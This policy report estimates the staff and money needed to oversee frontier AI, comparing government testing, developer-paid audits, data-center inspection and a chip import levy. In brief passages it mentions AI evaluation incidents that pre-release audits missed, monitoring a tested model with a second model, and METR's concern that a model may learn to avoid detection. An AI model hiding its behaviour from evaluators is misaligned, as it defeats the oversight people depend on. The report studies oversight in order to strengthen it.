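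AISI is making similar changes. Having a second model read everything the tested model does, at the same price per token, roughly doubles the computing bill. Someone also has to respond to alerts, and keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, or $1.25 million a year at $250,000 each. Checking old runs by hand would cost even more. At five minutes each, Anthropic's 141,006 runs would take 11,750 hours, so testers have to automate most of the reading and have experts review only the suspicious cases.

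Sealing the environment may also make the results less realistic. A model without internet access can't download tools that a real attacker would use, so it may appear less capable than it is. More open access creates other risks, and RUSI (2026), a British defense think tank, consulted 39 experts to identify which risks come with which kinds of access. A licensing office would have to decide how much realism to give up for safety, and defend that decision as well.

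Testers can still miss what they are looking for. Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release audits did not reveal the potential for behavior as severe as the July incidents. It has since added tests for that behavior, including a task with no permitted solution.

### AISI's and CAISI's resources

The British government provided £100 million in 2023 for the task force that became AISI. By May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was to receive up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, as Faivre and Cen noted. The full amount would pay for 40 people at $250,000 each, leaving nothing for computing or security.

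The two bodies share some work, such as a joint evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and both have tested safeguards for Anthropic and OpenAI. They can choose which models to examine and when, whereas a licensing office would have to review every application.

Suppose eight developers each submitted three models or major updates a year, and each evaluation took ten specialists six weeks. The 24 evaluations would occupy about 31 people full time and cost $7.8 million in staff pay. That would leave only $2.2 million of CAISI's $10 million for computing, new tests, monitoring and protection of the models.

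Anthropic's security work suggests that this would not be enough. From April the company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If they stayed three months, at $250,000 a year each, the work cost $9.4 million, nearly CAISI's entire funding for a year. Most of that work protected Anthropic's wider business, and a small testing office has far fewer systems to defend. But an office that held unreleased models without their safeguards would also be an attractive target.

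### Illinois's annual audits

States can avoid hiring evaluators by making developers hire auditors. Illinois became the first state to require this when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law uses the same revenue and compute thresholds as the California and New York laws. Each large developer must have an independent audit every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

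The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the bill for the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the two may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor needs access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. It may see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and limit its note-taking. The law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms that the enacted version lets developers impose such security measures.

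The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls, but does not have to test the model. The audit is much narrower than a capability evaluation. Each developer writes its own safety framework and sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a company could follow a weak framework perfectly and receive a clean report.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials therefore first see a version from which the developer has removed trade secrets and security details. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer that skips its first audit and up to $3 million for later violations. The bill sets no penalty for an auditor who does poor work, and no public body has to approve or inspect auditors.

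Illinois also requires each large developer to pay an equal or proportionate share of the agency's estimated costs of administering the law, plus any shortfall from earlier years. From 2027, a large developer cannot develop or operate a covered model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying the fee. This resembles a licence, but officials only have to check a form and a payment. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company of this size.

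### California's bills, the developers' pledges and the White House accord

Two California bills from 2025 would give officials more control over auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models for three years at a time. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a defense against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The attorney general could withdraw an organization's designation if its plan no longer controlled the risks adequately. That power would matter because developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier.

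AB 1405 would create a registry of AI auditors, who would have to enroll with a state agency, pay a fee and provide information for publication. Members of the public could report misconduct. The registry would help officials find auditors and notice repeated complaints, but being listed would not show that an auditor could tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

Some developers have offered access without being legally required to. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators inside its operations, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These evaluators could help determine whether a model that shows less bad behavior has improved or has learned to avoid detection, a problem METR raised. METR says that telling the difference requires deep access to internal systems, which an evaluator who receives only the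 finished model lacks.

On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator |
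|---|---|---|---|
| AISI or CAISI | Government | Taxpayers | The government that funds it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | No designated supervisor |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Developer, from designated organizations | Probably the developer, through fees | Attorney general |
| California AB 1405 | Whoever orders the audit | Whoever orders the audit | State agency, through registration and complaints |
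| Embedded evaluators | A matter for the company and evaluator | A matter for the company and evaluator | No public body |
| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Trump's appointee, without legal force |

### Who supervises the auditors

Private audits would take a substantial cost off the public budget. If an audit took ten specialists three months, at salaries of $250,000 a year, it would cost $625,000, and eight audits a year would cost $5 million. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, one audit would cost about an eighth of 1 percent of revenue. Audit firms can also match industry salaries more easily than a government can, and matching them has been a serious obstacle for the EU's AI Office. The models can stay on the developer's premises, so the state doesn't have to guard them.

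The state still has to know whether the audits are any good. Illinois bans payment by results, but a developer can still hire a different firm the next year, so an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. American companies choose and pay their financial auditors too. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, lawmakers decided that an auditor's professional reputation was not enough, and in 2002 Congress created a separate body to inspect the audit firms. Its budget has recently been roughly $350 million to $400 million a year, but it oversees far more firms than AI auditing would need, so that figure is not a forecast of what overseeing AI auditors would cost.

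Supervising AI auditors could cost much less. If officials repeated one of the eight audits each year, it would cost another $625,000, which fees on developers could cover. Officials would need unredacted files and people able to judge the work, and SB 315 guarantees neither. They would have to hire some of the specialists that private audits were supposed to let them do without.

There may not be enough qualified audit firms. CCIA has argued that no credible audit industry exists yet, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Some CCIA members would have to pay for audits, which is a reason for caution, but recent events support the concern. Anthropic and AISI both asked METR for an outside review of their July incidents, and OpenAI had used METR for GPT-5.6 Sol a month earlier. Irregular, whose platform was involved in Anthropic's incidents, had also worked with AISI on research into token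 budgets. Illinois's 2028 start date gives new firms time to form, but their likely clients are the companies they would audit.

Even with a well-supervised compliance audit, a licensing office would need a capability evaluation to decide whether to approve a model. The evaluation would have to come from the office's own staff or from a private tester whose methods the office could check.

A chip levy can use private testers much more easily. The independent laboratories that check China-bound chips for BIS only have to compare measurements with a specification, not judge what a model trained on those chips could do. If officials doubt a laboratory's work, they can send the same chips to another one and expect nearly the same numbers.

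## Inspecting data centers and checking what their chips compute

Tests of a finished model can show what it can do, but not how much computing went into training it or whether the developer trained another model and never submitted it. The laws in the European Union, California and New York all leave developers to calculate their own training compute. To check a developer's figure, an authority has to find out what the chips in the data center were doing.

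In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what a data center's chips compute, and later researchers have built on his proposal. As Ansari describes it, software on the chips would regularly save a snapshot of the model's weights and calculate a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the snapshot. Inspectors would then examine the logs from a sample of chips to check the developer's account of the training.

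Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Baker and colleagues worked out how governments could check on each other in this way. They assume that a whole state may be trying to deceive the inspectors. A domestic authority has an easier job because it can order a company to admit inspectors and punish it for refusing. Scher and Thiergart point out that such physical access can often replace technology that is not ready.

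### Compute accounting

In compute accounting, the authority counts the chips in a data center and multiplies that number by the hours they were available. It then subtracts the chip-hours that the operator has declared and inspectors have checked. If too few chip-hours remain for a training run above the threshold, inspectors don't need to know how they were used. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for chips rather than electricity, which has many other uses.

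Take a cluster of 1,000 H100s over a year, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. The figures are illustrative.

| Use over the year | Chip-hours | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Serving finished models to customers | 4,600,000 | Customer bills and traffic records |
| Declared training runs | 2,700,000 | Saved snapshots and re-run samples |
| Declared experiments | 700,000 | Job logs |
| Repairs and idle time | 360,000 | Maintenance records and power readings |
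| Unexplained | 400,000 | None |
| Total available | 8,760,000 | Chip count and cameras |

At an H100's 8-bit peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, the most that the chips could have done in the unexplained time is:

400,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10^15 = 2.88 × 10^24 operations

This is less than a third of the threshold, even at a peak speed that no real run sustains, so inspectors can conclude that this cluster did not carry out an undeclared run above 10^25 during the year.

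A training run of 10^25 operations needs at least 1.39 million chip-hours on H100s at full 8-bit speed. In a cluster of about 1,000 H100s, that is 16 percent of the chip-hours available in a year, so inspectors could leave up to that share unexplained without missing such a run. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, it is only 0.16 percent, probably less than the chips lose to repairs. A threshold of 10^26 operations would raise the allowance there to 1.6 percent, which is still demanding. Inspectors therefore need the most exact accounts from the largest data centers, where a licensing authority has the most reason to look.

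The declared hours can also be wrong. Suppose inspectors re-run part of the declared training in the example and find that it should have taken 1.5 million chip-hours instead of 2.7 million. The other 1.2 million bring the unexplained total to 1.6 million, just enough for a run above the threshold at full speed. The developer may have hidden such a run, or may simply have written inefficient software. To tell which, inspectors need to know how fast a given job should run on a given cluster. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

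The method covers only chips the authority knows about, so it needs a starting count from a source such as a chip registry, which export officials lack. Site inspection is also weaker when training is spread across many sites, because the unexplained hours at each site may be too few for a covered run even if the total across all sites is enough.

### Ways of checking the accounts

Ansari rates the readiness of 20 ways of governing AI hardware as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no new research), needing research, or speculative. The table uses those ratings for every method except network taps, whose entry comes from the unsolved problems that Baker and colleagues list. The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, so companies or intelligence agencies may have got further in private.

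| Method | Data collected | Trade secrets at risk | Readiness | Who installs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's records | Chip types, chip-hours, power and network use | Customers, and the size and timing of projects | Deployable now | The operator, which already keeps them |
| Cameras and inspectors | Chip counts, serial numbers, video | Hardware and building layout | Deployable now | The authority |
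| Workload classification | Power draw, traffic levels, chip activity | Timing of work, possibly the model's design | Deployable now if the operator cooperates, otherwise near-term | The authority for outside meters, the chip maker for protected counters |
| Limits on connections | Network layout and volume of traffic | Little beyond the layout | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it | The operator, under inspection |
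| Re-running declared work | Code, training data and snapshots of weights | Nearly everything of value to a rival | Needs research | The authority supplies the computers and the operator guards the exits |
| Network taps | Samples of data passing between chips or servers | Code, data and weights in transit | Needs research | Both sides, using devices that each has examined |
| Features built into chips | Signed logs of what each chip ran | Little, if the security works | Needs research | The chip's designer and manufacturer |

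The methods that are ready to use reveal the least about what the chips compute. An operator's logs record how many chips a job used and for how long, but inspectors can compare the logs with a cloud company's bills only if the developer rents its chips.

Inspectors could start work at once if the law gave them access. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit each data center, count the chips and set up cameras to show that none leave. The 1,000 H100s in the example would fit in 125 servers, so two people could read every serial number in a few days. In a data center with 100,000 chips, they could check a random sample. If 1 percent of the declared chips were missing, a sample of 300 serial numbers would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. Inspectors would have to return regularly, and cameras can't show what a chip is computing.

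Interviews and whistleblower programs need no new equipment. Baker and colleagues consider them among the quickest methods to set up, but say their effectiveness is unclear. It depends on how many employees know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they can lie.

### Re-running part of the work

Suppose the developer in the example saved 1,000 snapshots at equal intervals during its declared training. Inspectors choose some intervals at random. For each one, they load the snapshot from the start of the interval, repeat the training with the recorded code and data, and compare the result with the snapshot from the end. The two rarely match exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a difference to accept.

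If a tenth of the intervals were false, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96 percent of the time. Repeating 30 of the 1,000 intervals would take 81,000 chip-hours, or $162,000 at $2 an hour. Finding a single false interval among the 1,000 would cost far more, because inspectors would have to repeat most of the training. Baker and colleagues say that inspectors also need tests for records that a developer has invented, and that researchers have not finished developing these tests.

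The main obstacle is confidentiality, because inspectors need the weights, data and code to repeat the training, and a rival could use these to copy the model. Baker and colleagues propose using a small "trusted cluster". The authority supplies the computers and guards them against tampering. The developer controls every connection out of the room and supervises the people who go in, so that only a short result, such as pass or fail, can leave.

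Scher and Thiergart call shared infrastructure of this kind "a tall order" for rival governments. A domestic authority could instead re-run samples on the developer's own machines with inspectors present. This would cost less and keep the model in the building, but inspectors would have to trust machines the developer controls.

### Watching or limiting the connections between chips

A network tap copies a random sample of the data that passes between racks, servers or individual chips. Inspectors then check whether the sample fits the declared work. A developer could reasonably worry that the tap might also spy on it or sabotage a run. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design, scan every device and take some apart. The developer would also limit how much data the taps could send out. Engineers still have to build a suitable tap or find an existing one,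 and researchers have yet to show how to recognize a declared job from the samples.

A related design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that wipes secrets or disables the chip if someone opens it. The processor can record what the chip does or control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari still rates the design as needing research.

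A simpler option is to limit the connections so that a group of chips can serve a model but can't efficiently take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. If those chips generate 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, they send out 400 kilobytes a second. Groups training a 200-billion-parameter model together might have to exchange about 400 gigabytes at a time. Over a link limited to 10 megabytes a second, the text would use 4 percent of the capacity, but one exchange would take about 11 hours.

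Inspectors would need to check the cabling and the limit, but not see any code. The method suits only data centers whose operators have agreed not to train large models there. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would stop frontier training without also blocking legitimate scientific computing, so an authority would have to do that analysis before writing a rule.

### Features built into chips

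Many chips already have secure boot, which is meant to stop them from starting with unapproved system software. Baker and colleagues describe how an authority could build on it with approved software that makes each chip sign a certificate stating which code and data it used to produce a model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on a chip without showing each other their data. AISI has piloted it with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined in a safety evaluation.

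In principle, these features give the fullest account of a chip's work while exposing the least. But they depend on the security of a chip that sits in the operator's building. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Chipmakers usually can't fix hardware flaws after production. In Baker and colleagues' example, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

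Chips could also count their own operations, which would give an authority the number it needs to apply compute thresholds. H100s already contain performance counters, but these were designed for finding software faults, and Ansari considers them weak evidence against an operator who wants to deceive. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure features and another 4 years to get them into enough data centers. A government that passed a licensing law in 2027 would therefore have to administer it for years without these features.

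### Recognizing training from outside signals

Workload classification, which distinguishes training from serving customers, has the most new evidence of these methods. During training, chips draw high power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Power draw doesn't follow a regular cycle when chips serve customers, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

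Ansari reported in April 2026 that earlier classifiers had recognized training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model when operators cooperated. At the time, no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, and nobody had systematically tested classifiers against operators who disguised their work. Researchers have since published figures on both.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use, all of which Nvidia GPUs already provide. Their 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours in total, covered training, inference and other work such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The readings don't include the model's weights or data, but the operator's own software collects the readings, so an authority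 would need hardware that prevents false ones.

To avoid relying on that software, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, using 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and another 680 of disguised training. They expect a regulator to need physical access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring. The probe may also reveal a model's design, since other researchers have reconstructed designs from chips' physical signals.

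It would be much easier for an authority to install one meter on the whole building's power supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this in October with simulated data. Their method needs only two readings a second and follows the training rhythm as it speeds up or slows down.

In November, Kimpson (2026) returned to a single H200 and recorded its current for 23.4 hours for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. His monitor learned how the current behaved during the operator's declared work, serving a model and idling, rather than during training. It then raised an alarm when the current no longer fit that pattern.

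| Study | Equipment | Ordinary training detected | Disguised training detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs at once | 98.9% | 43–87% in the hardest unfamiliar cases | 3.06% of other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% of all workloads identified correctly | At least 99% for three kinds of disguise, 48–88% for a fourth | No separate figure; the 97% includes them |
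| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center | At least 96% of five-minute periods | At least 87% of day-long runs | 1% of periods for ordinary training, 0.1% of runs for disguised training |
| Kimpson | One H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second periods | At least 99.9% of periods, and all 188 short episodes | One alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |

How well a classifier detects disguised training depends heavily on whether its training data included similar disguises. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, detection fell below 90 percent for 5 of 20 kinds of disguise that were not in the training data. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their lowest result to at least 98 percent by adding a rule designed for that case, but an authority can't write such a rule for a disguise it doesn't know about. Kimpson's monitor avoids this problem because it needs no examples of training. It detected hidden episodes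 after a median of three seconds.

### How far the experiments are from a working data center

None of the four studies measured a working data center. Rahman and Tajdari came closest, with machines of up to eight GPUs. Kimpson's monitor was tested on one chip running a model with 168 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. The results for a whole building come from a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues warn that other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

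False alarms matter more as the number of chips grows. If every chip in the 1,000-chip cluster had its own probe and raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 114 an hour. If each took five minutes to handle, nine or ten people would have to be on duty around the clock, which would require about 47 employees for one small cluster. The 8.8-hour figure is very uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm, raised while the chip was idle. Kimpson's monitor raised no false alarms while the chip was serving a model, but that part of the test lasted only 28 minutes, too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour.

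A building-level meter would be much easier to staff. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per day-long observation, an authority watching 50 data centers would investigate about one false alarm every 20 days. The simulated method is therefore more promising for a small agency, if it works on real buildings.

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor also doesn't prove that anyone was training a model. The alarm sounded almost continuously when the chip ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. The operator would therefore have to declare everything it runs, and inspectors would have to supervise recordings of each type of work over several days. In one check, when the monitor had recordings from only one day, it flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. Keeping the recordings up to date would be a large task at a cloud company with thousands of customers. Kimpson did not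 test how this task grows with the number of declared uses.

Compute accounting must establish how much work the chips did as well as what type, and power readings are much weaker evidence of the amount. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured A100s and calculated the maximum hidden computation that a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. With power readings alone, the maximum was 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. It can exceed 100 percent because the researchers measured capacity in one number format, and the chip is faster in another. The maximum fell to 5.9 percent under the strictest conditions they considered, which included re-running the declared work.

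If the same percentages applied to the 1,000 H100s in the example, power readings alone could leave 3.7 × 10^25 operations a year unaccounted for, well over the threshold. Under the strictest conditions, that would fall to 1.9 × 10^24, well below it. But with 100,000 H100s under those same conditions, 5.9 percent of a year's capacity is 1.9 × 10^26 operations, enough for a training run above even the American states' threshold. In the largest data centers, an authority would need better evidence than power readings and re-runs can currently provide.

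### How many people it would take

No source gives the cost of an inspection service for data centers. The estimate below assumes 50 large sites, inspected using currently available methods plus supervised re-runs.

| Task | Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits | Three inspectors for a week every quarter, and as long again for travel and reports | 27 |
| Checking accounts and records | One analyst for every two sites | 25 |
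| Re-running samples and maintaining meters | One central team of engineers | 15 |
| Responding to alarms | Two people on duty at all times | 10 |
| Management, legal work and security | One central office | 15 |
| Total | | 92 |

At $250,000 each, the 92 employees would cost $23 million a year. Renting 500 H100s for re-runs at $2 an hour would add $8.8 million. The total of about $32 million, or $640,000 per site, is over three times the most CAISI was due to receive for fiscal year 2026, and it does not cover testing any models. The cost depends mainly on the number of sites, so an authority could save money by leaving out small data centers.

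The budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, offers a rough check on the $32 million estimate. In recent years the agency's regular budget for this work, known as safeguards, has been roughly €150 million a year for about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, or about €115,000 per location. The estimate per data center is around five times as high, but many of the IAEA's locations hold little material and need few visits, while all 50 data centers in the estimate are large. The comparison suggests that $32 million is a plausible order of magnitude for the visits themselves and probably not far too low.

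The IAEA's budget also leaves out much of the total cost. Plant operators measure their own nuclear material, and national authorities keep accounts that the IAEA checks. AI companies would likewise have to pay people to prepare declarations, save snapshots and accompany inspectors. If this took five employees at each site, a company would spend another $1.25 million a year per site, nearly twice as much as the authority.

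Inspecting data centers differs from nuclear inspection in several other ways. Nuclear material is radioactive, so detectors can find it at a border, as Ansari points out, but a chip gives off no such signal. The IAEA works in countries that have agreed to inspections and can't enforce its findings alone, whereas a domestic authority could fine a company or close a site. An inspector who leaks a model does damage that nobody can reverse, because anyone who gets the model can copy it.

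For staffing, the biggest difference between inspecting nuclear sites and data centers is how quickly a site's use can change. Nuclear material stays in a form that inspectors can weigh and seal, and turning it into a weapon normally takes considerable time and equipment. An operator needs only a few commands to switch a data center from serving customers to training a model. Week-long quarterly visits could confirm that the chips were still there, but the authority would depend on records and meters for the other 48 weeks of the year.

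## One cluster followed through both systems

Suppose a company imports 100,000 accelerators at $40,000 each, installs them in one American data center and uses them all for a single 90-day training run. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and averages 40 percent of that speed. A 25 percent levy with no exemptions would raise:

100,000 × $40,000 × 0.25 = $1 billion

The size of the training run would be:

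100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

The run passes the European threshold of 10^25 after about three days and the American states' threshold of 10^26 after about 29.

These figures are illustrative, and they overstate the duty for a given amount of training. They combine roughly the speed of an H200 working on 16-bit numbers with the price of a newer chip. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2024 that a Blackwell chip, the generation that includes the B200, would cost $30,000 to $40,000. A B200 is about 2.25 times as fast as the chip in the example, so about 44,000 of them could do the same training, and the duty would be about $444 million.

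The January tariff would probably not apply to this cluster. The chip's TPP is 16,000, which puts it in the first taxable band if its memory bandwidth is also within the band's limits. But at 2 kilowatts per chip, the data center would need 200 megawatts, enough to qualify for the exemption for large AI sites. The levy in the example has no such exemption until a later step adds one.

### The cluster at customs

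The chips arrive between January and March 2027 in 12,500 servers of eight chips each. The servers come in 250 shipments of 50. Each shipment contains $16 million of chips, on which the duty is $4 million.

Before the first shipment lands, the importer needs a customs bond, which guarantees that CBP will receive the duty. CBP normally sets the bond at 10 percent of a year's duties, or $100 million here. At an illustrative premium of 1 percent, the bond costs $1 million a year, probably more than the brokers' fees for all 250 entries.

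The broker must file an entry within 15 days of a shipment's arrival, and often files before it arrives. An entry summary and the duty are due within ten working days of the entry. The summary lists the importer of record, tariff codes, country of origin, quantity and value. The quantity is the number of servers, so an official who wants the number of chips has to check the invoice. If the building isn't ready, the importer can store the servers in a customs warehouse and pay the duty when it withdraws them for the domestic market.

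CBP's software checks the entries for missing or inconsistent data, specialists review some of them, and auditors may ask to see the importer's records for five years afterward. The duty usually becomes final about ten months after entry, and the importer then has 180 days to protest. The government will have collected the money in the winter, but some of the amount may still be subject to change after the training run has ended.

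Most disputes would be about the value of the goods. CBP sometimes lets an importer declare the price from an earlier sale in the supply chain, if the goods were already bound for the United States at that point. If that price was $35,000 per chip, the duty would fall by $125 million. If the duty covered whole servers, worth $400,000 each, it would raise $1.25 billion instead of $1 billion.

### The training run under the reporting rules

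The company decides on May 3 to start training on June 1. If it plans to offer the model in the European Union, it must notify the European Commission by May 17. It reports an estimate of 3.1 × 10^26 operations and explains the calculation, then starts training without waiting for an answer. The run passes 10^25 operations on June 3 and 10^26 on June 29, and it ends on August 29.

Under the abandoned BIS draft, the company would not have had to report the run until July 15, two weeks after it passed 10^26 operations. It might not have had to report the cluster, because the draft covered only clusters above 10^20 operations a second, and 100,000 of these chips have a combined peak of exactly that at 16-bit precision.

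New York asks for very different information. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the text of the state's registration rule, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. The statement includes:

- the company's legal identity and every name it does business under
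- its main address and its offices in New York
- its owners, down to a 5 percent stake if the company is private but only those with at least 50 percent if it is publicly traded
- three people whom officials can contact

A private company also lists anyone who held 5 percent or more in the previous five years. It renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or any important detail changes. The listed fields don't include the number of chips, the data center's address or the size of the training run, though the office can ask for more.

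The company may not have to file before June 1 if the data center is in another state. It likely will be, because Governor Hochul imposed a year-long moratorium on building large data centers in July 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). If the company's only connection with New York is offering the finished model there, it would have to file before release.

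Registered developers also file summaries of the risks from using their models internally. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says these are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so the summaries for this run are due July 30 and October 30. The developer must publish important changes to its safety framework within 30 days and keep the unredacted version for five years. National Law Review also advises companies to write a memorandum recording how they counted their computation. An investigator could ask for the memorandum, but the company does not routinely file it.

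### Who checks the developer

New York has divided the checking among several bodies. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) receives the filings and made its first full-time hire in September. The attorney general created a unit in November to lead enforcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). A research center at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review safety frameworks and will evaluate AI systems independently. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the center has $55 million in donations and capital.

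According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, more than 80 scientists will contribute to the center's work, but they can study only what companies disclose publicly. They could not examine the model in July, while the company was still training it, but could test it after its release.

Officials who knew the number of chips and the dates could do a useful check on this run. At full speed, the cluster could perform 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The company could report a total below 10^26 only by claiming that its chips averaged less than 13 percent of their peak speed, which an engineer would find suspicious. It could instead claim that it had trained four separate models for equal amounts of time. Each would have used 7.8 × 10^25 operations, below the American threshold but above the European one. Officials would need the training logs to decide whether there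 were really four models.

A licence would require two decisions, one before training and one before release. If a licensing office needed six weeks to evaluate the finished model, the company could not release it until around October 10. Renting 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs $4.8 million a day, so leaving them idle for six weeks would cost about $200 million. The company would presumably reduce that loss by using the chips for something else while it waited, but a delay in starting or releasing a model could still cost far more than the paperwork.

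### The two registers

| | Chip levy | Training rules |
|---|---|---|
| Data held | Importer, tariff code, value, origin, number of machines, duty paid | In New York, the developer's identity, owners and contacts, plus risk summaries; in the EU, the estimated operations and the method |
| Source | Importer or broker, with the seller's invoice behind it | Developer |
| Updates | With every shipment, and again if CBP corrects the entry | In New York, every two years or after a material change, with quarterly risk summaries; in the EU, when a model crosses the threshold |
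| Secrecy | Individual entries are confidential, but the government publishes totals | New York publishes the list of developers but not their contacts; the EU must publish a list of models but protect trade secrets |
| Means of checking | Invoices, bank payments, shipping papers and the goods themselves | Developers' logs, cloud bills if the chips are rented, model tests and inspections |
| Main gap | Where the chips run and what they compute | How many chips the developer has, and undeclared runs |

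Leaking some training records would do much more damage than leaking a customs entry, because a risk summary could describe how to misuse a model. States may still want to share these records so that each doesn't have to investigate the same developer. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sending confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would save the cost of building a new system but give more officials access to the reports.

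### A cost estimate for each system

The cost to the government has a fixed part, a part for each filer and a part for each shipment or run:

staff = fixed staff + (filers × hours per filer + items × hours per item) ÷ 1,800

The 1,800 is the number of hours one employee works in a year. An "item" is a shipment under the levy, a reported training run under a reporting system and an application under a licensing system.

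We assume the country imports 2 million accelerators a year at $40,000 each, so the levy raises $20 billion. The 100 importers would bring in 9,000 shipments, 5,000 like those in the example and 4,000 smaller ones. On the training side, we assume eight developers, each with three models or major updates a year.

Federal pay for an experienced analyst in Washington (grade GS-13) starts at about $120,000, and the ordinary pay scale tops out just under $200,000. Benefits, offices and equipment add to this. The Congressional Budget Office's average of $240,000 per new BIS employee is a reasonable guide to the full cost, and the estimate below rounds it up to $250,000.

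| | Chip levy | Reporting | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed staff | 10–30 | 5–20 | 15–40 |
| Filers | 100 | 8 | 8 |
| Hours per filer | 36–180 | 450–1,800 | 900–3,600 |
| Items | 9,000 | 24 | 24 |
| Hours per item | 0.2–2 | 75–450 | 2,250–4,500 |
| Data center inspection staff | 0 | 0 | 0–92 |
| Total staff | 13–50 | 8–34 | 49–208 |
| Computing | None | None | $2.4–17.2 million |
| Total annual cost | $3.3–12.5 million | $2.0–8.5 million | $14.7–69.2 million |
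| Annual cost per filer | $33,000–125,000 | $250,000–1.1 million | $1.8–8.7 million |

The staff numbers and hours are assumptions, not figures from an agency's budget. The levy's fixed staff update the definition of an accelerator, maintain the software and handle legal questions. CBP can add them to its existing workforce of more than 60,000, while a licensing office has to build most of its system from scratch.

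The low case for a licence is based on the developer's own count of its computing operations, as existing laws are, and includes about ten specialists working for six weeks on each model evaluation, as assumed earlier. The high case doubles the evaluation time and adds the inspection service for 50 data centers estimated in the previous section. Computing costs cover model tests in both cases and re-runs of training in the high case.

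Staffing at the EU's AI Office gives some support to the reporting estimate. The office has around 36 people supervising a handful of leading companies, just above the top of the estimated range. They also have the power to test models, so an office that only handled reports could probably manage with fewer.

Processing the cluster's 250 shipments and one importer's file would take CBP 86 to 680 hours, or about $12,000 to $94,000. Reviewing one application to train and release the model would take a licensing office 2,250 to 4,500 hours, or $312,500 to $625,000, not counting computing costs. CBP would have good reason to spend more than the minimum, because if the importer understated the chips' value by 5 percent, the government would lose $50 million, four times the high estimate of what the whole levy would cost to run for a year.

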